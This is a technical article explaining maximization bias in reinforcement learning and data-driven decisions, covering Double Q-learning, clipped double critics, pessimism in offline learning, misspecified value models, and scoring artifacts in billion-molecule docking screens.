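Chris Watkins introduced *Q-learning* in 1989. The agent keeps a table with a number for every action in every *state*, a situation such as arriving at a particular junction. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts 90% as much if it arrives one step later and 81% as much after two steps.

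After each action, the agent observes a reward r and a new state s′, and adjusts one number in the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the *target*, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward it. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 2, the highest estimate in the new state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference between 5 and 11, to 5.6.

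The agent can therefore learn from every step without waiting for the sequence to end. If the agent uses a table and keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates eventually converge to the true values, but this can take a very long time.

### How an overestimate spreads

Suppose a state has ten actions that are all worth 0, and the errors in the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 1.54, and Q-learning uses that estimate in the target for whatever action led to the state. Reinforcement learning researchers call this overestimate *maximization bias*. Nagarajan, White and Machado treat the term as another name for the optimizer's curse in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (2025).

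The bias then spreads to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action that led to the state looks worth about 1.39 instead of 0. If the state before it also has ten such actions, with new errors of the same size, the highest estimate there averages 0.9 × 1.54 + 1.54, or about 2.9. One state further back, it averages about 4.2. As the chain gets longer, this average approaches 15.4, although every true value in the chain is 0.

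Random rewards are one source of error, and approximation is another. Most modern systems have too many states to list in a table, so they use a neural network, which has to estimate the values of states it has not seen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) isolated approximation error by taking ten equally good actions and fitting a curve for each to its exact values at a few sampled states. The highest of the ten curves was still above the true value almost everywhere. A flexible curve that passed through every sampled point was less accurate between the points than a stiffer one, and errors were larger where the samples were further apart.

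### A losing action that leads to many noisy ones

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the usual reference for the term "maximization bias", illustrate it with a game that has two states, A and B. The agent always starts in A. If it goes right, the game ends with a reward of 0. If it goes left, it gets 0 and arrives in B, where it can choose among many actions. Each action ends the game with a normally distributed random reward that has an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average, whichever action the agent picks in B.

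The agent in the simulation explored by choosing at random 10% of the time, so even a perfect learner would have gone left in 5% of games. Q-learning went left in most of the early games and still did so about 10% of the time after 300 games. The results are averages over 10,000 runs.

A simplified version shows why the mistake lasts. Suppose B has ten actions, the agent has tried each equally often, and it estimates each action's value as the average reward so far. Going left looks better than going right if the highest of the ten averages is above 0. The last column shows how often going left looks better under the double estimator, which uses half of the tries to pick an action and the other half to estimate that action's value.

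| Tries of each action in B | Left looks better, using the highest average | Left looks better, using a double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 46% |
| 10 | 99% | 41% |
| 100 | 82% | 24% |
| 400 | 21% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The highest average stays above 0 in a typical run until the agent has tried each action about 240 times. If B had 100 actions instead of ten, it would take about 630 tries of each.

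With only two options, noise alone can't make the learner choose the worse one more than half the time. At first, the learner goes left nearly every time because its estimate for left is the highest of ten estimates, while its estimate for right is a single exact value.

### The double estimator

The bias arises because the same errors that get an action chosen also inflate its estimated value. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separates choosing the action from estimating its value. Its *double estimator* randomly divides the data into two sets, A and B, picks the action with the highest average in set A, and uses that action's average in set B as its value. Cross-fitting, which some analysts use to correct the results of experiments, relies on the same idea.

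Van Hasselt proves that the double estimator never overestimates the best action's value on average:

1. Set B played no part in the choice, so its average for the chosen action is unbiased. Whatever action set A picks, the estimate from set B averages that action's true value.
2. The chosen action's true value is at most that of the best action.
3. The estimate therefore averages the best action's value if set A always picks a best action, and less if it sometimes picks a worse one.

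Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and the better one has the higher estimate in set A 75% of the time. The double estimate then averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5, which is below the true maximum of 10. If the actions are equally good, choosing either one gives the maximum value, so the estimate is unbiased.

The double estimator's underestimate can be as large as the overestimate it replaces. Suppose a state has one action worth 1 and nine worth 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 1.75, which is 0.75 too high. A double estimator with the same standard deviation in each set picks the good action 34% of the time, so its estimate averages 0.34, which is 0.66 too low. An agent comparing this state with a sure reward of 0.5 would usually take the sure reward, although the state's best action is worth twice as much.

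*Double Q-learning* applies the method at every update. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and repeats four steps:

1. It chooses an action, usually the one with the highest average across the two tables, and observes the reward r and the new state s′.
2. It flips a coin to decide which table to update.
3. If the coin picks Q₁, it finds the action in s′ that has the highest value in Q₁. Call this action a*.
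4. It moves Q₁(s, a) toward r + γ Q₂(s′, a*).

If the coin picks Q₂, the tables swap roles. Each experience changes only one table, so the two sets of errors come from different data. Van Hasselt proves that both tables converge to the true values under conditions similar to those for Q-learning. In Sutton and Barto's game, maximization bias has almost no effect on Double Q-learning.

### Roulette

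Van Hasselt tested both algorithms on American roulette. The agent can make any of 170 bets of $1 each or walk away, which is worth $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After a bet, the agent faces the same choices again, so the best plan is to walk away at once.

The agent updated its estimates of all 171 actions 100,000 times, with a discount factor of 0.95. With a learning rate that weighted all past targets equally, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. With a rate that gave more weight to recent targets, they were between $9.58 and $9.64. Both sets of estimates made betting look better than leaving the table. Double Q-learning's estimates converged much more quickly and did not fall far below the true values.

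The estimates can grow this large because every bet returns the player to the table, so the highest estimate is part of every bet's target, including the target of the bet it belongs to. An error that added $1 to every target would eventually raise every estimate by $20 (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …).

Some bets are also noisier than others. A $1 bet on a single number returns $36 one time in 38, and a $1 bet on red returns $2 nearly half the time. Both lose 5.3 cents on average, but the standard deviation of the payout is about $5.76 for the number and $1.00 for red. After 100 plays of each bet, the one with the highest average payout will almost always be a bet on one number or a few.

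Van Hasselt distinguishes this bias from an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the agent gathers evidence. Q-learning still overvalued the bets by almost $10 or more after trying each one 100,000 times.

### Why only uneven overestimation matters

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver derived a minimum for the overestimate that doesn't depend on bell curves or independent errors. Suppose a state has m equally good actions. The agent's errors add up to zero across the actions, and their average square is C, which is above zero. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

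√(C / (m − 1))

With ten actions and an average squared error of 9, the minimum is 1. The proof takes four steps:

1. Call the largest error e. The errors add up to zero, so at most m − 1 of them are positive, and the positive ones add up to at most (m − 1)e.
2. The negative errors must add up to the same amount. Their squares are largest when one action has the whole negative error, which gives at most (m − 1)²e².
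3. The squares of the positive errors add up to at most (m − 1)e². All the squares together are therefore at most m(m − 1)e².
4. The squares add up to mC, so e² is at least C/(m − 1).

The minimum occurs when nine estimates are 1 too high and the tenth is 9 too low. This pattern is unusual, and typical overestimates are larger. If the ten errors are instead independent draws from a bell curve with a spread of 3, their average square is still 9, but the highest estimate is about 4.6 too high on average. As the number of actions grows, the minimum falls but the typical overestimate rises.

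Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimation makes choices worse only when some states and actions are more overestimated than others. In roulette, Q-learning overvalued all the bets by nearly the same amount. This made betting look better than walking away, whose value was not inflated because no choices follow it.

In *ADDQ*, Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) analyze a game with noisy actions on both sides. They prove that the overestimate of a side's value grows in proportion to the noise in the rewards, grows only slowly with the number of actions, and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries. Suppose the left side has ten actions worth 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the right side has ten worth −0.1 with a standard deviation of 5. After 100 tries of each action, the highest average is typically about 0.25 on the left and 0.67 on the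 right. The agent needs about 950 tries of each action before the left side looks better in a typical run.

Van Hasselt and colleagues examined whether the bias matters in practice using the deep Q-network (DQN), a system that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, with a neural network instead of a table. The games involve almost no chance, which seemed to favor accurate estimates, but DQN overestimated its results in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores began to drop as its value estimates grew enormously.

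DQN already kept an older copy of its network to compute targets. In *Double DQN*, the current network picks the action and the older copy values it. *Double DQN* raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. Scores fell in some games, including Centipede, which dropped from 63% to 21%. DQN had already played Pong perfectly despite a slight overestimate.

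An algorithm can also make better choices without estimating values more accurately. Van Hasselt found that, in a small maze with random rewards, Double Q-learning took a much better route than Q-learning, even though their estimates for the starting state were about equally far from the truth.

### A fair value for a choice that still favors noise

The double estimator corrects the value that the agent gives to the chosen action, but the agent still picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a state has three actions worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3. With a single set of estimates, the agent picks the noisiest action 43% of the time, and the state's estimated value averages about 1.5. The double estimator brings that average to the correct value of 0, but the agent still picks the noisiest action 43% of the time. If the agent splits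 a fixed amount of data in half, every standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the 43% doesn't change.

Double Q-learning therefore removes the advantage of actions that lead to states with many noisy choices, which is why it avoids going left in Sutton and Barto's game. Within a state, however, the noisier actions keep their advantage.

Splitting the evidence does more harm when the options' true values differ. Suppose titotal's charity evaluator splits the evidence on each of the 30 charities in half, picks the winner from one half and values it with the other. The error spreads in each half are about 71 for the well-evidenced charities and 283 for the speculative ones. A speculative charity now comes first even more often than the 93% of the time it did with all the evidence. The best-looking speculative charity saves about 58 lives per million dollars, and the estimate from the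 second half also averages 58. The best-looking well-evidenced charity would have saved about 142.

In reinforcement learning, an accurate value for a poor choice can also keep the agent making it. In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) study a model in which every update adds random errors. They prove that whenever Double Q-learning's values settle in this model, they equal the true value of a policy that picks whichever action looks best after the errors, and so keeps making mistakes.

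The example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 per step, or move to the second state and earn 1 per step forever. The discount factor is 0.99, so staying forever is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. The errors are evenly distributed between −1 and 1. An agent that knows the true values will still choose to stay despite these errors, because the gap of 10 is far larger than they are.

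Suppose, however, that the agent currently values the first state at 100.16. Staying then looks worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or 100.26, and moving looks worth 100. The errors are larger than this gap of 0.26, so the agent stays only 62% of the time. With that behavior it earns about 100.16 on average, so the estimate is correct and learning doesn't raise it. Ren and colleagues compare such points to saddle points, where learning can stall for a long time without being permanently stuck.

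### Taking the lower of two estimates

A different remedy penalizes noise directly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger developed it for robots and other systems whose actions vary continuously, such as the force applied to each joint. These systems often use an *actor-critic* method, in which an actor network chooses the action and a critic network estimates its value. Training adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimated values.

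*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that actor-critic methods also overestimate values, even without an explicit maximum. On two simulated walking tasks, the critic's estimates were clearly above the rewards the robot went on to collect. The Double DQN approach barely helped, because the actor changes so slowly that the current network and the older copy make nearly the same errors.

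Fujimoto and colleagues' *clipped double Q-learning* trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. The method tends to underestimate, which they consider far preferable to overestimating. The actor avoids underestimated actions, so those errors don't spread through later updates. The drawback is the hot stove effect, in which the agent may never return to a good action it has underrated.

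*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them. If both estimates are unbiased, with independent bell-curve errors and the same error spread, the distance averages 1.13 error spreads, so the lower estimate is on average about 0.56 error spreads below the true value. An action with an error spread of 1 is therefore underestimated by an average of 0.56, and one with an error spread of 3 by 1.69. Taking the lower estimate is a form of *pessimism*, which ranks options by their estimate minus a penalty that grows with uncertainty.

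Whether the penalty outweighs the advantage of noise depends on the number of options. The next table shows how often the noisy option comes first when, as before, it has an error spread of 3, the others have an error spread of 1, and all are equally good.

| Options on the list | Equal chance | Highest single estimate | Highest of the lower estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% | 27% |
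| 10 | 10% | 31% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 20% | 10% |

With two or three options, taking the lower of two estimates reverses the advantage of the least understood options. With ten or more, it only reduces that advantage, because the penalty stays at 0.56 standard deviations of the error while the winning estimate exceeds the true value by more as options are added.

Taking the lowest estimate from more critics makes the penalty larger. On average, the lowest of three estimates is 0.85 standard deviations of the error below the true value, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. But *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) reports that changing the number of critics in this way did not improve on published results in a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

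The penalty depends on how much the critics disagree. Fujimoto and colleagues train both critics on the same stored experience and the same targets, so the critics' errors are partly shared. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the penalty falls by half, to 0.28 standard deviations of the error. If both critics overrate an unfamiliar action by the same amount, taking the lower estimate doesn't correct the mistake. This matters most when the agent learns from fixed data and can't test the action.

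Fujimoto and colleagues also take the minimum only in the targets, while the actor learns from one critic. This therefore penalizes actions that lead to states with noisy value estimates. They expected this to favor states whose values the critics can estimate precisely, and so to make changes in the actor's behavior safer.

The evidence on performance is mostly favorable. Their full method, which also delays updates to the actor and smooths the critics' estimates, did better than earlier methods on every task they tried. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) reports clearly worse results on three simulated movement tasks after removing the second critic. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) found no loss of performance from using the minimum in one agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, although other researchers had suggested that it makes such agents explore too little.

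### Deep Double Q-learning and newer methods

Double DQN trains only one network, so its two sets of estimates are closely related. Nagarajan and colleagues went back to van Hasselt's original design and trained two sets of estimates, each supplying the values for the other's targets. They call this Deep Double Q-learning and tested two versions on 57 Atari games, one in which the two sets share most of a network and one in which each has its own.

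Both versions scored higher than Double DQN overall. The shared network overestimated slightly less than Double DQN, and the separate networks usually underestimated. But training became less reliable as the estimates became more independent. The separate networks did badly in a few games, including Tennis and Venture. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each network its own store of experience, following the original theory, performance fell sharply in almost all of the 11 games tested. They suggest that the two networks became too different from each other.

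Separate networks also failed in one game, Battle Zone, where the estimates fell without limit after Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of updates. Critics of overestimation seldom discuss this kind of failure. Nagarajan and colleagues stress that their results don't show that less overestimation caused the higher scores.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, gave agents between 20 and 80 actions with an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. As the number of actions grew, Q-learning overestimated more and Double Q-learning underestimated more. Van Hasselt's proof implies that the double estimator has no bias when all actions are equally good, but it assumes that the data in each set are independent samples. An agent that chooses its own actions stops trying those it underrates, which may explain part of Double Q-learning's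 underestimation.

Their method falls between the two algorithms. It takes the K actions with the highest estimates in one table, then uses the largest value that the other table gives to any of them. With K = 1 this is Double Q-learning. When K equals the number of actions, the second table is used both to select the action and to value it, which brings back the upward bias. For some K in between, the upward and downward biases should roughly cancel. In the game Asterix, Li and colleagues report average scores at least 53% higher than those of the best competing methods. A value of K that removes the average bias can still leave noisy actions with an advantage over precise ones, since the method selects for high estimates in both tables.

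Döring and colleagues instead vary the correction from action to action. Their agent learns the whole distribution of rewards that may follow an action, not only the average. The wider that distribution is compared with those of the other actions in the same state, the more the agent relies on the Double Q-learning update rather than ordinary Q-learning. The correction is therefore strongest where noise is likely to inflate the estimates most.

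However, the width of the distribution is an imperfect guide to error because it mainly measures risk. In their analysis, the measured variance is an average of the variance of the rewards, no matter how many times the agent has tried the action. An action with steady rewards that the agent has tried twice could therefore look safer than a roulette bet it has made a million times, even if the estimate for the steady action is much less accurate.

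## Learned value models that are optimized beyond their data

A program that keeps acting can correct some of its mistakes, because it tries the actions it overrates and sees the results. Many programs must instead choose using only old records. They use the records to fit a *value model*, which predicts how good any option would be, and then search for the option with the highest prediction. This search tends to pick options unlike any in the records, where the predictions have the largest errors.

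### Why the search leaves the data behind

Suppose a farmer has records from 100 fields. The fertilizer used averaged 100 kilograms per hectare, with a standard deviation of 10, and yields rose by 0.02 tonnes for each extra kilogram. Yields also varied by about 0.5 tonnes between fields that got the same amount. If the farmer fits a straight line to these records, the error spread of its prediction for x kilograms is

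0.5 × √(0.01 + (x − 100)² / 10,000)

This comes to 0.05 tonnes at 100 kilograms, 0.26 at 150 and 1.0 at 300, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance from the records.

These figures cover only *sampling noise*, the error that comes from having a limited number of records. They hold only if yields follow a straight line, but too much fertilizer damages crops. The line predicts 4 more tonnes at 300 kilograms than at 100, but a real field given 300 kilograms might produce almost nothing. Statisticians call this error *misspecification*, meaning that the model's form can't match reality. Ten thousand more fields with about 100 kilograms each would nearly eliminate the sampling noise at 300 kilograms but wouldn't reduce the misspecification.

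If the model is a rising line, the program will always recommend the largest amount it may consider. Flexible models such as neural networks can bend either way outside the data, so they overrate some unfamiliar options and underrate others, and the search picks the overrated ones. There are usually many unfamiliar options. A machine with ten controls and ten settings for each has 10 billion possible combinations, so a factory that has recorded a million of them has covered one in 10,000. Neural networks also tend to make overconfident predictions for unfamiliar actions, according to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

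### Offline reinforcement learning

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning from a fixed dataset. The Q-learning update uses the highest action-value estimate in the next state as part of its target. Offline, that estimate may belong to an action that never appears in the data for that state.

Suppose a state has ten actions. Two of them are worth 1 each, and the records contain many tries of both, so the model's estimates for them have errors with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The other eight are worth 0 and have never been tried. The model's estimates for them average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. An untried action then has the highest estimate about 71% of the time. An agent learning offline can't try that action and find out that it is worth 0.

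The error can reinforce itself. *SMAC* (2026) describes how overestimating an unseen action makes the target too high, which can push the agent toward choosing more such actions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers had studied the problem before the rise of deep learning, and that it later became central to three algorithms. Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup published the first, BCQ, in 2019. Aviral Kumar and colleagues followed with BEAR the same year and CQL in 2020. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2019 that ordinary algorithms played Atari games well after learning from a very large and diverse set of recorded games, but that their performance collapsed when the set was smaller or less exploratory.

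Most methods now use one of three remedies, according to *SMAC*. Some train the agent to act much like the people or programs in the records, some keep unseen actions out of the targets, and some lower the estimates of unseen actions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes building the targets from actions whose estimates are less uncertain.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) point out in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that an agent penalized for departing from past behavior may never find the best course of action, even with unlimited data. Poor examples can also mislead it. If the records contain a few games by an expert and many random ones, an agent that imitates the average player will play badly, while one that penalizes uncertainty can still follow the expert. Some departure from the data can help. *Epistemic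 Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2024 method whose targets blend recorded actions with slightly unfamiliar ones, which reduces overestimation without giving up all generalization.

### Choosing the highest lower bound

A pessimistic method can subtract a penalty large enough to turn each estimate into a lower bound, which the true value almost certainly exceeds. Buckman and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 actions that each pay 0 or 1. The first pays 1 with probability 99%, and the records contain 10,000 tries of it. The other 999 each pay 1 with probability only 1%, and the records contain one try of each.

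At least one of the 999 bad actions will almost certainly have returned 1 on its only try, so its average is 1. The good action's average will be about 0.99, so choosing the highest average almost always picks a bad action. A standard formula gives lower bounds that hold for all 1,000 actions at once with 99% probability. It subtracts 0.024 from the good action's average and 2.4 from each of the others. The good action's lower bound is then about 0.97, compared with −1.4 for a bad action that returned 1.

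The general guarantee for pessimism applies when every estimate is within some margin of the true value and the decision maker subtracts each option's margin from its estimate. The margins may differ between options.

1. The chosen option's true value is at least its lower bound.
2. Its lower bound is at least as high as the best option's, because it was chosen.
3. The best option's estimate is at most one margin below its true value, so its lower bound is at most two margins below.
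4. The chosen option is therefore worse than the best one by at most twice the best option's margin.

If the best supplier's estimate is accurate to within 3 points, a pessimistic company loses at most 6 points, however poorly it understands the other suppliers. A company that takes the highest estimate can lose far more if it badly overrates a single supplier. Buckman and colleagues argue that this danger is typical, because real problems have many bad courses of action, few good ones and too little data to evaluate most of them, so the most overestimated one is probably bad.

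*Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) studies choices that depend on each person's characteristics, such as which patient gets which drug. It proves that, across problems in which the data cover the best policy to at least a given degree, no other method can improve on pessimism's worst-case loss by more than constant and logarithmic factors. That loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many records.

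Pessimism has a good worst case, but that doesn't make it the best rule. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compare three rules for picking the highest-scoring option from a fixed set, with a given number of records for each option. The first rule scores an option by its average minus a margin, the second by its average alone, and the third by its average plus a margin, like the upper confidence bound rule. Xiao, Wu and colleagues prove that all three have nearly the same worst-case loss, which depends on the option with the fewest records. They also prove that no rule is close to the best in every situation, because any rule that does as well as possible in one loses arbitrarily more than a better-suited rule in another.

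The best rule depends on which options the records cover. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when most of the records were about the best option or the tenth best. Adding a margin did best when the good options had hardly any records and all the worse ones had many, because any option with hardly any records was then a good one.

The first situation is much more common if luck decides which options have many records. Suppose five of ten options, chosen at random, are well tested. The proof by Xiao and colleagues implies that pessimism has a better guarantee than adding a margin for at least 251 of the 252 possible sets of five. The possible exception is the set of the five worst options. With only two options, each of these rules was better half the time. As the number of options grew, pessimism soon became the best of the three rules in nearly all the simulated cases.

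Past decision makers usually try what they expect to work, which strengthens the case for pessimism. But if a new class of options is better on average than the old one, as in the last column of the supplier table, the records cover mainly the worse options, and a pessimistic decision maker will keep choosing them.

### A perfect experiment with a false result

The pessimistic guarantee assumes that the margins are wide enough. If they allow only for sampling noise, a misspecified model can have tiny margins and still be completely wrong. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example in which such a model also passes the usual checks.

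In terms of fertilizer, let the amount t run from 0 to 1, the most the equipment can spread. The yield rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 100 at some amount p, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at the full amount. A researcher runs an ideal experiment, with an unlimited number of fields, amounts assigned at random across the whole range and no variation between fields. The researcher then fits the model "yield = βt" by least squares:

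1. The best-fitting β is the average of t × yield divided by the average of t².
2. The average of t² is 1/3, and the average of t × yield is 100(1 + p)/6.
3. β is therefore 50(1 + p), which is positive, so the predicted yield is highest at the full amount.
4. The prediction there is 50(1 + p), and the true yield is 0.

The next table shows what happens as the peak moves toward the full amount. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error across all fields.

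| Amount with the highest yield | Typical error of the model | Predicted yield at the full amount | True yield at the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 99.95 | 0 |

The model's average error falls from the top of the table to the bottom, while its error at the recommended amount grows. Only a tiny share of the fields lie beyond the peak, so they hardly affect the average error, but the search picks its recommendation from that region.

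Splitting the data doesn't reveal the problem. Cross-fitting and the double estimator work because two halves of the data have different random errors. Here the data are unlimited, so both halves produce the same line, with the same error. Random assignment doesn't help either. It ensures that the fields given more fertilizer weren't better to begin with, but a straight line still can't fit a curved response.

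Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden collapse is unlikely in practice, but they needed it because their example has only one input. With dozens of inputs, there are many rare combinations in which a simple model could be far off without much effect on its average accuracy.

A more flexible model would have found the drop in this example. But flexible models need *regularization*, a penalty that keeps them simple unless the data strongly support more complexity, and this also causes errors. In a second example, refugees can go to town A or town B, and a trait such as language skill improves their chances of work equally in both. Because nearly all past refugees went to B, it is unclear from the records whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, and regularization splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model therefore predicts that a poor score on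 the trait does less harm in A, recommends sending everyone with a below-average score there, and predicts a gain that doesn't exist. The model's form is correct and enough data would remove the error, but two models trained on separate samples still have nearly the same error.

### Why allowing for noise doesn't help

Suppose the fertilizer experiment has 10,000 fields instead of an unlimited number, and the peak is at 0.99. Sampling noise then gives β an error spread of about 0.17. Even after subtracting ten times that spread, the predicted yield at the full amount is still about 98. The recommendation doesn't change, because the noise in the prediction is proportional to t, so the lower bound is also a rising line that is highest at the full amount.

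Comparing several models doesn't reveal an error they all share either, just as taking the lower of two critics' estimates doesn't correct one. Two straight lines fitted to different samples will give nearly the same estimate at the full amount, so a penalty based on their disagreement will be close to zero.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) calculates how much a decision's average result on past data overstates its future performance, and subtracts that amount. The main part of this bias is inversely proportional to the number of records. The paper considers decisions such as choosing a portfolio, where past returns show what any mix of shares would have earned. By contrast, a farmer's records don't show what a field would have produced with a different amount of fertilizer, so a model has to estimate it.

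*Inverse probability weighting* checks a recommendation without such a model. It uses only the cases in which the past choice matched the recommended one, and gives more weight to matches that were less likely. In the fertilizer example, the about 100 fields that received more than 0.99 would be enough to show that something was wrong. But with many options, few cases match, so the result is very noisy.

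Bastani and colleagues studied this problem by placing simulated refugees in 43 American locations. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could change the overall employment rate when every location was full. They trained three kinds of models on 33,000 refugees, used each to place 1,000 others, and then used the same model to estimate how much employment would rise. All three predicted gains, and estimates of this kind reached around 60%. Published studies of real placement algorithms have reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. Inverse probability weighting was right on average but too noisy to show whether the placements had raised employment. This is because only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would have gone to the recommended location by chance if all locations were equally likely.

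The simulation shows that the method can report large gains when there are none, but it doesn't show that the real algorithms fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, the developers of one algorithm responded with new estimates that don't depend on a predictive model, to establish that their gains are real.

Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in the journal *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement with the same kind of model, and 35 used the very same model. The danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, which is enough to make a model look accurate but too little for an independent check.

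### Policies that a later test can confirm

In their 2025 paper, Bastani and colleagues proposed looking for policies that have both a high expected gain over the current policy and a high expected *z-score* in a later test by inverse probability weighting. The z-score is the gain divided by its standard error. The higher it is, the more likely the test is to confirm the gain.

Suppose a past experiment gave each of 1,000 patients a new treatment or the old one with equal probability. In half the patients, the new treatment raises a health score by 2 points, and scores otherwise vary by 5 points. In the other half, it raises the score by 3 points, and scores otherwise vary by 60 points. The test compares each score with the average for the patient's group.

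| Policy | Average gain over the past experiment | Expected z-score | Chance of passing a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment for everyone | 1.25 | 0.9 | 24% |
| New treatment for the steady half, random treatment for the rest | 0.5 | 4.5 | 99.8% |

The first policy is two and a half times as good, but the test will probably fail to confirm it. The second gives up the gain in the volatile half so that the variation in that half's scores doesn't obscure the result. Bastani and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the current one. It makes small changes wherever an improvement is expected, and larger ones where the gain is larger and the outcomes vary less. In this example it would give the new treatment to all of the steady half and to 50.5% of the volatile half. Treating more of the volatile half would increase the expected gain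 but lower the z-score.

Under unusual conditions, maximizing the expected gain can even make confirmation harder as the number of patients grows. One algorithm calculates the whole range of trade-offs and leaves the choice to the decision maker.

The method favors options that are easy to verify, so it will pass over some better ones. It also depends on a model to predict which patients benefit, and a misspecified model can still lead to a poor policy. The later test would reveal a poor policy if past patients had some chance of receiving each treatment. If nobody had received the new treatment, the test would have no matching cases.

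### Searching billions of molecules

Drug researchers can test some of the options their models rank highest. *Docking* programs give each molecule a score that estimates how well it would fit into a protein. Chemical suppliers now list billions of molecules they could make on request. Researchers dock whole libraries of these molecules, then order a few dozen or a few hundred of the most promising.

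The scoring formula is a rough approximation, and its flaws give a few molecules extremely high scores. Researchers say these molecules "cheat" the score. Practical Fragments (2024), a drug discovery blog, describes them as apparent winners that turn out to be completely inactive in the laboratory.

Rare errors matter more in a larger library. If one molecule in 10 million has a scoring error large enough to rank it above every real binder, a library of 10 million contains about one such molecule, and a library of a billion contains about 100, enough to fill the top 100. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* compared libraries of 3 million to 3 billion molecules and found that molecules like these can crowd the very top of the ranking.

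Larger libraries have still produced better results so far. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, searched for molecules that block AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. They report that 2% of the tested molecules were active with a library of 99 million molecules, 25% with 1.7 billion and 37% with 13.2 billion. The newest screen also found more potent molecules.

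The exact percentages are uncertain. In the smallest of these screens, researchers tested only 44 molecules, so 2% is about one active molecule. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* compared the first two libraries and reported only a twofold improvement. It also found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests. The percentages also depend on the definition of "active". Of the 241 molecules tested from the largest library, 106 (44%) were active under the loosest cutoff and 24 (10%) under a cutoff 40 times stricter.

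Mailhot and colleagues got these results partly by spreading their 241 tests across molecules that ranked in the top one in 250,000, instead of taking only the highest scores. They report that in earlier screens against three proteins, the share of active molecules was highest at around the top one in 100,000, and artifacts began to appear within the top one in a million. A library of 10 million molecules has only ten in that last group, but one of 13.2 billion has 13,200. A team that tested the 1,000 highest scores from the larger library would be testing only molecules from the range where artifacts appear.

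They also tested only negatively charged molecules, because chemists already knew that the enzyme binds almost nothing else. In the screen of 1.7 billion molecules, more than 96% of the 727 in the top-scoring group were negatively charged, and most of the others were scoring artifacts. Artifacts therefore did not dominate that list, and the charge rule removed many of them.

Most of the ranking remains useful. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* found that hit rates rose steadily with the docking score. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports the same for a library of 2.6 billion molecules. That library also gave more potent molecules than one of 7 million, although researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. If a quarter of the tested molecules are active, a project can succeed even though most of its top choices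 fail. Someone who had to commit to the single highest score would be much worse off.

A second scoring method can catch many of the artifacts if its errors differ from those of the first. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) rescored top-ranked molecules with two other kinds of physical calculation. For nine proteins, this moved inactive molecules down the list and left most of the true binders in place. Two straight lines fitted to the same fertilizer data could not catch each other's errors, because they share the same mistake.

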